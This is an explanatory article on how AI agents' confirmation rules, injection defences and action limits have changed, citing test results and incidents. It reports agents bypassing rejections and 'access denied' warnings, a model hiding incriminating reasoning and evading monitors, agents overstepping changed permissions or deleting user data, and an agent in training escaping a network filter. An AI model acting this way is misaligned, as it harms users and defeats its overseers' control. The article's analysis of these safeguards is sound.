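In tests based on red-teaming, ChatGPT agent resisted some attacks better than the o3 version of Operator and others worse. It ignored irrelevant instructions on the screen 95% of the time, compared with 89% for Operator. But when an attack tried to make it find private data and send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. These tests covered the model without the monitors and confirmations around it, so they overstate how often an attack would have worked on a customer.

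Newer models resist injection much better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems with automated attacks, tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of two months earlier.

OpenAI has also tested "dots", the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and keeps working through email and other connected apps, so strangers have many chances to send it something malicious. Across 100 test runs, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of which were attacks meant to make them forward mail, reveal private information or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI gave the attacking model the dots' confirmation policy in advance, which makes the result stronger, but all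 the attacks came from OpenAI's own system.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning may have become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. This matters less for honest mistakes, such as picking the wrong Anna, which an agent has no reason to hide.

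### Confirmation in newer models

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it instead trained the model to follow a policy written in the system prompt, which OpenAI could update quickly and developers could adapt. It also replaced the confirmation test with what it called an improved version. GPT-5.4 Thinking and the o3 version of Operator both scored 94% for confirmation in general, but on different tests.

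OpenAI ran older models on the new test too, so scores can be compared across models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for seven models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the three versions of GPT-5.6. All of them asked for confirmation before at least 98% of financial transactions and 98% of high-stakes messages. Overall confirmation scores ranged from 91% to 94%, with no upward trend.

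Surprisingly, models that improved so much at other things didn't improve at this. The remaining cases may be matters of opinion. Trained annotators disagree about whether an action is reversible, so a model could "fail" by making a choice that many users would prefer. Or OpenAI may not want a higher score if it would mean asking users many needless questions. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether either explanation is right or the models simply fail to recognise risk.

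OpenAI also tests whether its models accidentally destroy a user's data. It places the user's own changes among the files the agent is working on, then checks whether the agent overwrites them. The tests cover programming, but in an office agent the same fault would mean removing a colleague's entries while tidying a shared calendar.

Scores have improved unevenly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), they rise from 76% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 90% for GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.6 results, which OpenAI published three months later, GPT-5.5 scored 88% and the new Sol model scored 83%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions and trained the behaviour into the model, which may explain some of the drop. Sol both finished the task correctly and left the user's changes alone only 44% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.5.

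Cleaning up after a long job is harder still. OpenAI asked models to undo their own changes while keeping the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in 8% of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 53% and GPT-5.5 in 57%. This is a large improvement in a few months, but GPT-5.5 still failed in 43% of cases, so an agent's offer to put everything back deserves caution, especially if other people have been working in the same place.

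### Harder tests of the same rule

In September 2026, OpenAI published a more demanding test of agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. It designed the tasks to be easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default.

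| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no written policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no written policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

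The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It had much less effect on Astra, which had already learned most of the restraint in training. This suggests that instructions can at least partly make up for a less careful model. But the policy had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent can leak data without recognising that the action needs approval.

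Sol's results also show how much a score depends on the test. In July, Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions. In the September test, with the policy in place, it still made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is plausible. An agent told to "buy these shoes" can easily recognise the purchase and ask first. But if a manager writes "renew the licence" and the company has two, the agent may think it already has permission for the one it picks.

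OpenAI has also tested what agents do after something stops them, and Astra respected explicit rejections much more reliably than warnings it came across by itself. In one test, an automated reviewer had just rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same action, while Astra never did. In another, the agent met a warning such as "access denied". Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the outside safeguards that might have blocked the attempts, but 19% is still a high rate for an agent that works in people's accounts.

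Agents can also fail when permissions change during a task. OpenAI gave dots 49 tasks in which something changed halfway through, such as the user withdrawing permission. The dots adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 where the change in permission was explicit. In the other four, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was still allowed to do.

OpenAI then gave dots a series of related tasks and changed what they were authorised to do, sometimes without telling them. The dots had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. They overstepped in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these violations was severe. Typically, a dot carried information from one task into an unrelated one or edited a shared document.

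Old permissions are a problem for any agent that keeps working for weeks. If a user lets an agent email the caterers about a party, and a month later asks it to arrange the office lunch, the agent may treat the old permission as still valid, and the user may not remember giving it. Most confirmation tests cover one task at a time, so they can't detect this problem.

### From tests to real use

Synthetic requests are probably clearer than real ones. A generated test for banking refusals might ask the agent to move $5,000 to a named account, which is easy to recognise as a banking request. A real user might say "deal with the post", and the agent would come across an unpaid bill an hour later. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator might be used in new ways and make different kinds of errors after release, and that even a perfect test score wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour in practice.

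Some of the tests were also very small. ChatGPT agent passed all ten manual tests of whether it refused to make high-stakes decisions based on sensitive data, and all eight tests of whether it avoided sharing such data by mistake. With so few tests, the true failure rates could still be as high as about 26% and 31%, respectively.

Deliberately hard tests can overstate how often agents misbehave. To get closer to normal use, OpenAI replayed 50,319 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its programming agent. It found misbehaviour that it rated at least 3 on its severity scale in 0.131% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.083% with GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra. Milder problems appeared in about 20% and 15% of tasks, respectively. OpenAI's employees aren't typical users, but these rates are probably a better guide to everyday work than the 18.8% from the treacherous workplace test.

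A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In similar replays, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work. To check whether suspicion explained GPT-6 Sol's improvement, OpenAI excluded every task where a model had expressed it. Serious problems still fell by about 37%, compared with 36% in the full comparison. This suggests that suspicion didn't explain the improvement, though the check can't rule out suspicion that a model didn't express.

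*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, it failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A model that keeps working on a problem has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, and a short test includes only the first few.

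Nobody would think to test for some of these unwanted actions. Anthropic attributes a group of incidents with its own models to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user hadn't intended. A confirmation test usually gives the agent a task that includes a risky step and checks whether it asks before taking that step, so the test can't easily cover a step the task never called for.

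### Which safeguards failed

Williamson asked the agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, to order ingredients for a pavlova and assumed that it would check with her before paying. It tried to complete the purchase at New World, a New Zealand supermarket, without checking with her. The shop had her card details on file and didn't ask for a security code, so there was no payment form that might have required her to take over. The order failed only because the card had expired.

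It isn't clear whether Perplexity's agent broke a rule or didn't have one. The difference hardly matters to the customer. Because her card details were saved, the agent didn't have to stop for her to enter them, and it didn't stop to ask for confirmation. A payment service that required her approval would have worked regardless of how the agent was trained.

Summer Yue and the Replit user had given their agents clear instructions, but nothing outside the model enforced them. At PocketOS, a required approval might have stopped the deletion, but the more basic failure was that one agent had access to both the main database and its backups. If the agent had not had access to the backups, the company could have restored its data even if a tired employee had approved the deletion.

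These incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because people report disasters but not the inboxes an agent sorted without trouble. OpenAI's recall scores don't apply to them either, because they involve different products. The study of about 7,500 programming runs is more useful for comparing designs. The agent that asked for permission overstepped least often, but the products also differed in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

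## How restrictions are loosened, kept or tightened

Anthropic launched Claude Duet 21 months after OpenAI launched Operator. By then, agents resisted prompt injection much better, although OpenAI's models asked for confirmation about as reliably as before. Like Operator, Duet refuses to trade shares or move money between bank accounts. OpenAI still tells developers to make their agents ask before every email. Most of the loosening was in who could use an agent, which sites it could visit and how closely the user had to watch it.

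### Email, deletions and money since January 2025

In the table below, "not named" means that the developer's published rules don't mention the action, though a broader rule may cover it.

| Product or guidance | Send an email | Delete a calendar event | Buy something | Move money between bank accounts | Trade shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Confirm, under watch mode | Confirm | Confirm | Refuse | Refuse |
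| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Confirm, under watch mode in the browser | Not named | Confirm | Refuse | Not named |
| OpenAI's guidance for outside developers, June and November 2026 | Confirm each time | Confirm each time, as deleting data | Confirm each time | Confirm each time, as a financial transaction | Confirm each time, as a financial transaction |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, July 2026 | Can't sign in | Can't sign in | Can't pay | Can't sign in | Can't sign in |
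| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, November 2026 | Confirm if hard to reverse | Confirm if hard to reverse | Confirm | Not named | Not named |
| Claude Duet, October 2026 | Confirm if potentially sensitive | Confirm, as deleting information | Confirm each time | Refuse | Refuse |

Only OpenAI's rows can show a company changing its own policy, and even those cover different products with different users. The last row shows only that a second developer placed similar restrictions on bank transfers and share trading.

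Between the first two rows, OpenAI changed how it classified bank transfers. It had listed Operator's refusals among its safeguards against the model's mistakes. The system card for ChatGPT agent instead put account transfers in the section on harmful or disallowed tasks, alongside gambling and buying regulated goods, and described them as financial activities with "elevated consequences".

This matters because a more accurate model weakens the case for a ban meant to prevent mistakes, but not for a ban on a task the company disapproves of. OpenAI didn't explain the change. It may only have been tidying its headings, since moving your own savings isn't disreputable and the risk of paying the wrong person was the same in July as in January.

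Claude in Chrome is hard to place in the table because the user's settings determine whether it asks before sending email. It is banned from trading shares whatever the settings.

Google gives developers who build on its models a different kind of limit, a recommendation that restrains an agent only if the developer follows it. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide to a preview tool for operating software through the screen, recommends close supervision for important tasks. It also advises developers to avoid the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected". Read strictly, this advice would keep an agent out of most inboxes, because they contain sensitive data. OpenAI's advice for similar work is to keep a person involved in anything hard to reverse, which allows the agent to do far more.

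### How ChatGPT's new browser gained logins and payments

The clearest case of loosening within one product is in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer, multi-step tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs its users to Work (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). Work includes a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer instead of the user's own.

In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser could open only public pages. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it didn't accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped. The browser could still check whether a restaurant had a table, find an item in a nearby shop or ask businesses for quotes through their public forms. ChatGPT could use connected apps for some work that the browser couldn't do.

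In late August, OpenAI added website sign-in to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer hoped to use the browser for the tedious weekly task of checking analytics and new podcast sponsorship bookings on sites that require a login. By November, it could also make payments after the user confirmed them. OpenAI now suggests using it to sign in to a utility account and compare plans, prepare an appointment booking for the user's approval, or reconcile invoices and update the records in a company's accounting software.

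OpenAI's help pages gave no reason for lifting either limit. Judging by the timing, OpenAI probably lifted the sign-in limit because it had built a safe way to enter passwords, not because the model made fewer mistakes. The browser had no safe way to receive a password in July. The feature OpenAI introduced in August has a form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees them. A second model also checks each sign-in request for phishing, in which a fake page tries to steal the user's password, before the user sees the request. There is no similar clue about payments.

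The browser also started out stricter than the product it replaced. A year earlier, ChatGPT agent could work on signed-in sites after the user took over to enter a password, and it could complete a purchase with approval. The new browser could do neither at launch. A developer that changes how an agent works may therefore bring back a restriction it had already relaxed, then relax it again within a few months.

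OpenAI seems to have loosened watch mode, which paused ChatGPT agent's work if the user left while its browser was signed in to an email or bank account. The cloud browser now keeps working on signed-in sites after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and OpenAI mentions no exception for email or banking. This addresses the early complaint that Operator was hardly worth using for email, but the user may no longer be watching when the agent opens a harmful message.

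OpenAI said in July 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as it improved other safeguards and learned from use. It set no score the agent had to reach and no date for the decision, so outsiders can't check whether it met its own conditions for letting people stop watching. It also said it might revisit the restricted network access and the disabled memory, but didn't say what that would depend on.

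### More users and fewer hand-overs

A developer can also loosen a restriction by giving more people access to the agent, without changing any rule about its actions. At launch, OpenAI limited Operator to US subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan and said it would extend access to cheaper and business plans once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". A later OpenAI help page lists ChatGPT agent as available on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans in all supported countries.

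Giving more people access to an agent increases the number of accidents, even though each user's risk stays the same. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in a serious loss. If a thousand people each give the agent ten tasks a month, the developer can expect one such loss a month. With a million users, it can expect a thousand losses. Starting with a small group therefore makes sense even if the agent seems safe, because the first serious failures will affect few people. OpenAI counted "broader user reach" among the new risks of ChatGPT agent and said it had added safeguards partly for that reason.

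OpenAI also capped use at 40 requests a month on Plus and 400 on Pro. The caps reduced the number of possible accidents, but OpenAI presented them as ordinary usage limits, and the cost of running the agent explains them as well as safety does.

Anthropic released Duet to a small group first, much as OpenAI had done with Operator. Help Net Security reports that Duet is a research preview with a waitlist, open to Pro and Max subscribers in the US. An outside firm has tested the service with access to its source code, but further testing of the cloud browser and the sign-in form was still under way at launch, which is a particularly good reason to start with a small group. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report weaknesses.

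Another kind of loosening lets the agent do steps that the user once had to do by hand. Operator's instructions required it to hand control to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for outside developers who build agents on its models, required this only for the last step of changing a password and for getting past a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure site.

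| Step | Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI's advice to developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a site | Hand over | The user's first request can be enough |
| Solve a CAPTCHA | Hand over | Confirm each time |
| Move a file | Confirm | The user's first request can be enough |
| Delete data | Confirm | Confirm each time |
| Send a message | Confirm | Confirm each time |

Operator was a finished consumer product and the guide is advice to other companies, so the two columns don't show one agent changing over time. Still, the rows that differ are mostly ones where a mistake is easy to fix, for example by logging out or moving a file back. Restrictions on deleting data and sending messages, which are often impossible to undo, got no looser.

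CAPTCHAs are an unusual case because a wrong answer harms nobody. Sites use them to keep software out, and a user's approval doesn't give the agent the site's permission. OpenAI doesn't explain why it considers the user's approval sufficient.

Restrictions on payment details have changed in a similar way. OpenAI's always-on dots can now buy things with a card the user has stored in a feature called Wallet. In its release notes, OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents. It also says that the user's approval doesn't by itself confirm an order, so users should look for the merchant's confirmation.

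When Operator stopped for the user to type in a card number, the pause protected the number and also let the user notice mistakes on the shop's real checkout page, such as two pizzas instead of one. Stored cards remove that pause, and Amanda Williamson's pavlova order went through without one. With a stored card, the user has to catch such mistakes from the approval request alone.

### Fewer requests for approval

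In its guide for developers, OpenAI distinguishes actions that need a fresh confirmation from actions that the user can approve in the original request. If a user writes "log in to my library account and upload this form", the agent can do both without asking again. The user can also approve in advance accepting a browser's permission prompt, passing an age check, moving or renaming files, and sharing specific sensitive data for a stated purpose. If the approval is missing or unclear, the agent should ask just before it acts.

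For the second group, OpenAI wants the agent to ask before acting even when the user has explicitly requested the action. If a user writes "email Anna that I'm running late", the agent should still ask before it sends the email. The same list includes deleting data, completing financial transactions, changing who can open a document, installing newly downloaded software and taking medical-care actions. OpenAI doesn't explain the distinction, but a possible reason in the email example is that the user gave the instruction before the agent had written the message or chosen an address, so the user hasn't approved the wording or confirmed that it's going to the right Anna. With an upload, the user has usually already named the file and the site.

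This approach can be too strict, because OpenAI puts unsubscribing from notifications in the same group as sending money. A user who asks an agent to unsubscribe from 30 newsletters has made the request clear and can fix a mistake by signing up again, so it would be unreasonable for the agent to ask for approval 30 times.

OpenAI advises developers to group several risky actions in one confirmation if they are about to happen and are well defined, but to leave out later steps that are still unclear. An agent could therefore show the 30 newsletters in one list, but it couldn't ask for permission to "tidy up the inbox as needed", since the user wouldn't know what they were approving. OpenAI also tells developers not to have the agent ask at the start of a task if it can still make safe progress. An agent that first finds the flight and fills in the passenger's name can show the user an actual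 booking with a date and a price, rather than only a plan.

There is an exception for private information. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, even before anyone presses "submit", probably because some pages collect text as it is typed. So the agent must ask before it types a medical history, and its request should name the data, the recipient and the purpose. This rule covers part of the risk that watch mode was meant to address, a leak before the final click, but it relies on the agent to recognise sensitive information rather than on the user to notice the leak.

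Duet loosens the restriction on sending email more than any of OpenAI's published rules do. Anthropic has it ask before sending *potentially sensitive* messages, so it can presumably send routine ones, such as "see you at three", without asking. Anthropic's reason is approval fatigue. It said that too many requests "teach people to tap through them" and that it would keep adjusting the balance.

Suppose, for example, that an agent writes 100 emails, 20 of them sensitive, and gets 5% of each kind wrong. If it asks the user about all 100, and the tired user catches half the errors, an average of 2.5 wrong emails go out, including 0.5 sensitive ones. If it asks about only the 20 sensitive ones, and the more attentive user catches 90% of the errors in those, the average number of wrong emails sent rises to 4.1, but the number that are sensitive falls to 0.1.

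Those figures are invented, and they assume that the agent can tell which emails are sensitive. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks may miss some sensitive emails. If they missed a fifth of them in this example, the number of wrong sensitive emails sent would rise to 0.28, still lower than when the agent asks about every email. The policy looks worse if users stay attentive. If they caught 90% of the errors in all 100 emails, asking every time would let through only 0.5 wrong emails, 0.1 of them sensitive. So Duet's rule is a sensible loosening if Anthropic is right about fatigue. If it isn't, the rule spares users some requests but lets through more routine mistakes and no fewer sensitive ones.

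"Sensitive" also has to cover more than private information. An email that quotes a client $500 instead of $5,000 contains no health record or card number, but the mistake could be costly. Help Net Security doesn't explain how Duet would judge whether such an email needs approval.

A developer can also let a model approve some actions for the user. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before it opens a new website. The user can switch to "Auto approve", where ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it looks unsafe, or to "Always allow", which OpenAI doesn't recommend. The user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting.

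OpenAI's cloud browser separates permission to enter a site from permission to act there. Always allowing a shop's site removes the usually routine request to open it, but the user still gets a request before the agent buys anything. Standing approval is therefore much less dangerous than in Claude in Chrome, where always allowing a webmail site may also remove the request before the agent sends an email.

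Anthropic limits standing approval in Duet by the type of action. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, even if the user has often approved similar ones. This includes those in background routines, which Duet runs without a new request from the user. Someone who has Duet reorder printer ink every month must therefore approve each payment, whereas they would only have to set up a subscription with the shop once.

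### Bans that outlasted the first agents

Duet's rules fall into four groups, if its separate rules on information are included:

- **Barred even with approval:** getting into someone else's account, trading securities, and moving money between bank accounts.
- **Approval every time:** payments, creating accounts and possibly some other actions.
- **Approval, with no published rule on repeats:** sending potentially sensitive messages and deleting information.
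- **Never shared, even if the user asks:** passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, and government identification numbers.

The ban on using other people's accounts is more about consent than about mistakes. A user can accept a risk to their own inbox but not to a colleague's. The ban will also block some harmless work, such as paying an elderly parent's bills from the parent's account with their permission, because Duet has no obvious way to confirm that permission.

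The ban on sharing identification numbers may be the restriction users notice most, because visa applications, airline bookings and tax forms often require a passport or tax number. Duet can presumably fill in the rest of the form and leave that field to the user, but the user then has to be available, and Duet is meant to work while they are away. However, a leaked passport number can be useful to a criminal for years.

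The ban on "moving money between bank accounts" is harder to interpret. Duet is allowed to make payments with approval, but paying rent by bank transfer is both a payment and a movement of money between accounts. The ban might apply only when the agent uses a bank's own transfer page, or only to transfers between accounts the user owns. Help Net Security's summary doesn't settle this, and a user would probably find out by trying.

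Anthropic's reported explanation of the safeguards gives no specific reason for banning transfers and trades. A ban could still make sense with better models. In the earlier example, even when the agent was wrong only 1% of the time, refusing was better than asking if a mistake would lose more than about $520. Many people have more than that in a savings account, so one wrong transfer could exceed the threshold. But the same reasoning would allow a $20 transfer, so it supports a spending cap better than a total ban. Anthropic hasn't announced a cap for transfers.

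OpenAI's current position is less clear. Its list of confirmations for developers includes "financial transactions", with no exception for bank transfers or share trading, and none of the list's three levels requires the agent to refuse. This suggests that an outside company could build an agent that moves a customer's savings after asking the customer to confirm. OpenAI's own consumer agent may still refuse, because the help page for its cloud browser, which doesn't mention transfers or trading, warns that ChatGPT "may restrict an action" and leave the user to finish the task.

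If OpenAI does let others build agents that do what its own product declines to do, the January 2025 ban was partly a decision about which service to sell. The same action can reasonably be too risky for one company's agent and acceptable for another's. A bank that builds a transfer agent can check the payee against its own records, cap the amount and delay the payment for an hour, but OpenAI had none of those options when Operator clicked through the bank's website.

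Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is documented as having replaced a consumer agent's refusal to make bank transfers with a confirmation step in any of these products. That change would test the words "For now". Payments in the cloud browser come closest, since they went from impossible to allowed with approval. But OpenAI had never described an ordinary purchase as too dangerous for an agent, and Operator was buying groceries in 2025.

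### Who may change a limit

OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users may all want different rules. OpenAI ranks their instructions in a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave.

The same framework covers instructions that leave something out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the model should work out which actions depend most on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those when appropriate. If a user who has stayed at two hotels writes "book the usual hotel", the model would have to assume which one they mean, though it may not have to assume the number of guests. The document treats errors in carrying out a task as a separate problem, for which it recommends limiting side effects and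 being open about uncertainty.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise changes concerning teenagers and false premises, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and smaller edits. None of the named changes is about which actions an agent may take, and the detailed rules on confirmation have been changing elsewhere.

At launch, ChatGPT agent accepted no custom instructions from outside developers, so only OpenAI could change its restrictions. Under the written confirmation policies that OpenAI adopted in March 2026, the model follows both OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions and any policy the developer writes for a particular product.

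A florist might use an agent to order stock. Under the old arrangement, the agent would have asked before every purchase because OpenAI had trained it to. Under the new one, the florist's software supplier could tell the agent to order roses from an approved wholesaler without asking and to confirm everything else. A hospital using the same model could require approval for each order. OpenAI's high-risk rules and usage policies would still apply to both.

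OpenAI justified the change by saying that it would speed up updates and give developers more freedom, and that users might eventually be able to adapt the policy too. It didn't claim that the model had become safe enough to need fewer confirmations. Developers now set the policy, so whether the change loosens any restrictions depends on what each of them writes.

In March, OpenAI did not yet let users adjust the policy. Its example of a change they might make was stricter rules in some areas. Letting users add confirmations is easier for a developer than letting them remove some, since the developer can hardly be blamed if an agent asks too often at the user's own request. But a user who turns on every confirmation may approve them all without reading, and be no safer than before.

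Employers have had more say over restrictions. OpenAI left ChatGPT agent off by default in Enterprise workspaces, so the workspace owner had to switch it on. The owner could then limit it to certain roles, choose which apps it could use, and ask OpenAI to block particular sites. A firm worried about payments could have had its bank's whole domain blocked and still let staff use the agent for research. Employers had less ability to check afterwards what the agent had done, because OpenAI included the conversations in the company's compliance logs but not the individual steps on the virtual computer.

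Website owners can also restrict an agent, and neither OpenAI nor the user can overrule them. Some sites block automated browsers altogether. OpenAI publishes instructions for owners who want to allow its agents, and says it works with them on access. So when an agent fails to complete a booking on an airline's site, the airline may have imposed the limit, even though the customer sees it as a refusal by ChatGPT.

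Users loosen limits mainly by giving instructions, so the agent needs to know whose instructions count. OpenAI tells developers to treat only what the user writes directly as permission. An email, a calendar invitation or a web page never counts by itself, even if the user pasted it into the conversation. If a colleague's message ends with "no need to check with me, just send the file to everyone", and the user pastes it in with "deal with this", the agent should still ask before it sends anything. Otherwise, anyone who could get the agent to read a message could change its rules.

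In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, the person whose money is at risk can often choose how frequently the agent asks for approval, but can't lift the strictest bans.

### Tighter enforcement and a pause

In November 2026, OpenAI's advice to developers listed the same actions as in June for an agent to hand over to the user, confirm with the user or take with advance approval, even though the company had released a new flagship model in between. But its advice on enforcing those lists was stricter. In June, it told developers to treat confirmation as part of the product's design and gave them text to add to the agent's instructions. By November, it also told them to apply the rules in their own software, because instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

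The newer advice covers agents that send a batch of actions at once, or write a short program that performs dozens, instead of making one click at a time. If the third action in a batch is "delete", the developer's software should stop before it, get approval and only then continue. With a program, the software has to check each restricted operation as the program runs, since a user who approves "run this script" may not know that it deletes anything. If the user declines, the software should tell the model exactly what did and didn't happen, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the files had been deleted.

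Building a confirmation step into the software makes agents stricter in practice without adding to the list of risky actions. In some tests, OpenAI's models fail to ask before acting, but such a model can't delete a file unnoticed if the software waits for the user's answer. Two agents with the same published policy may therefore differ greatly in how well they follow it, depending on whether the developer took the advice to add this step.

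Limits can also tighten abruptly. In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool-based training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Nine days after the incident, it launched its dots on GPT-6 Astra, so the pause evidently didn't cover every agent it offered to customers.
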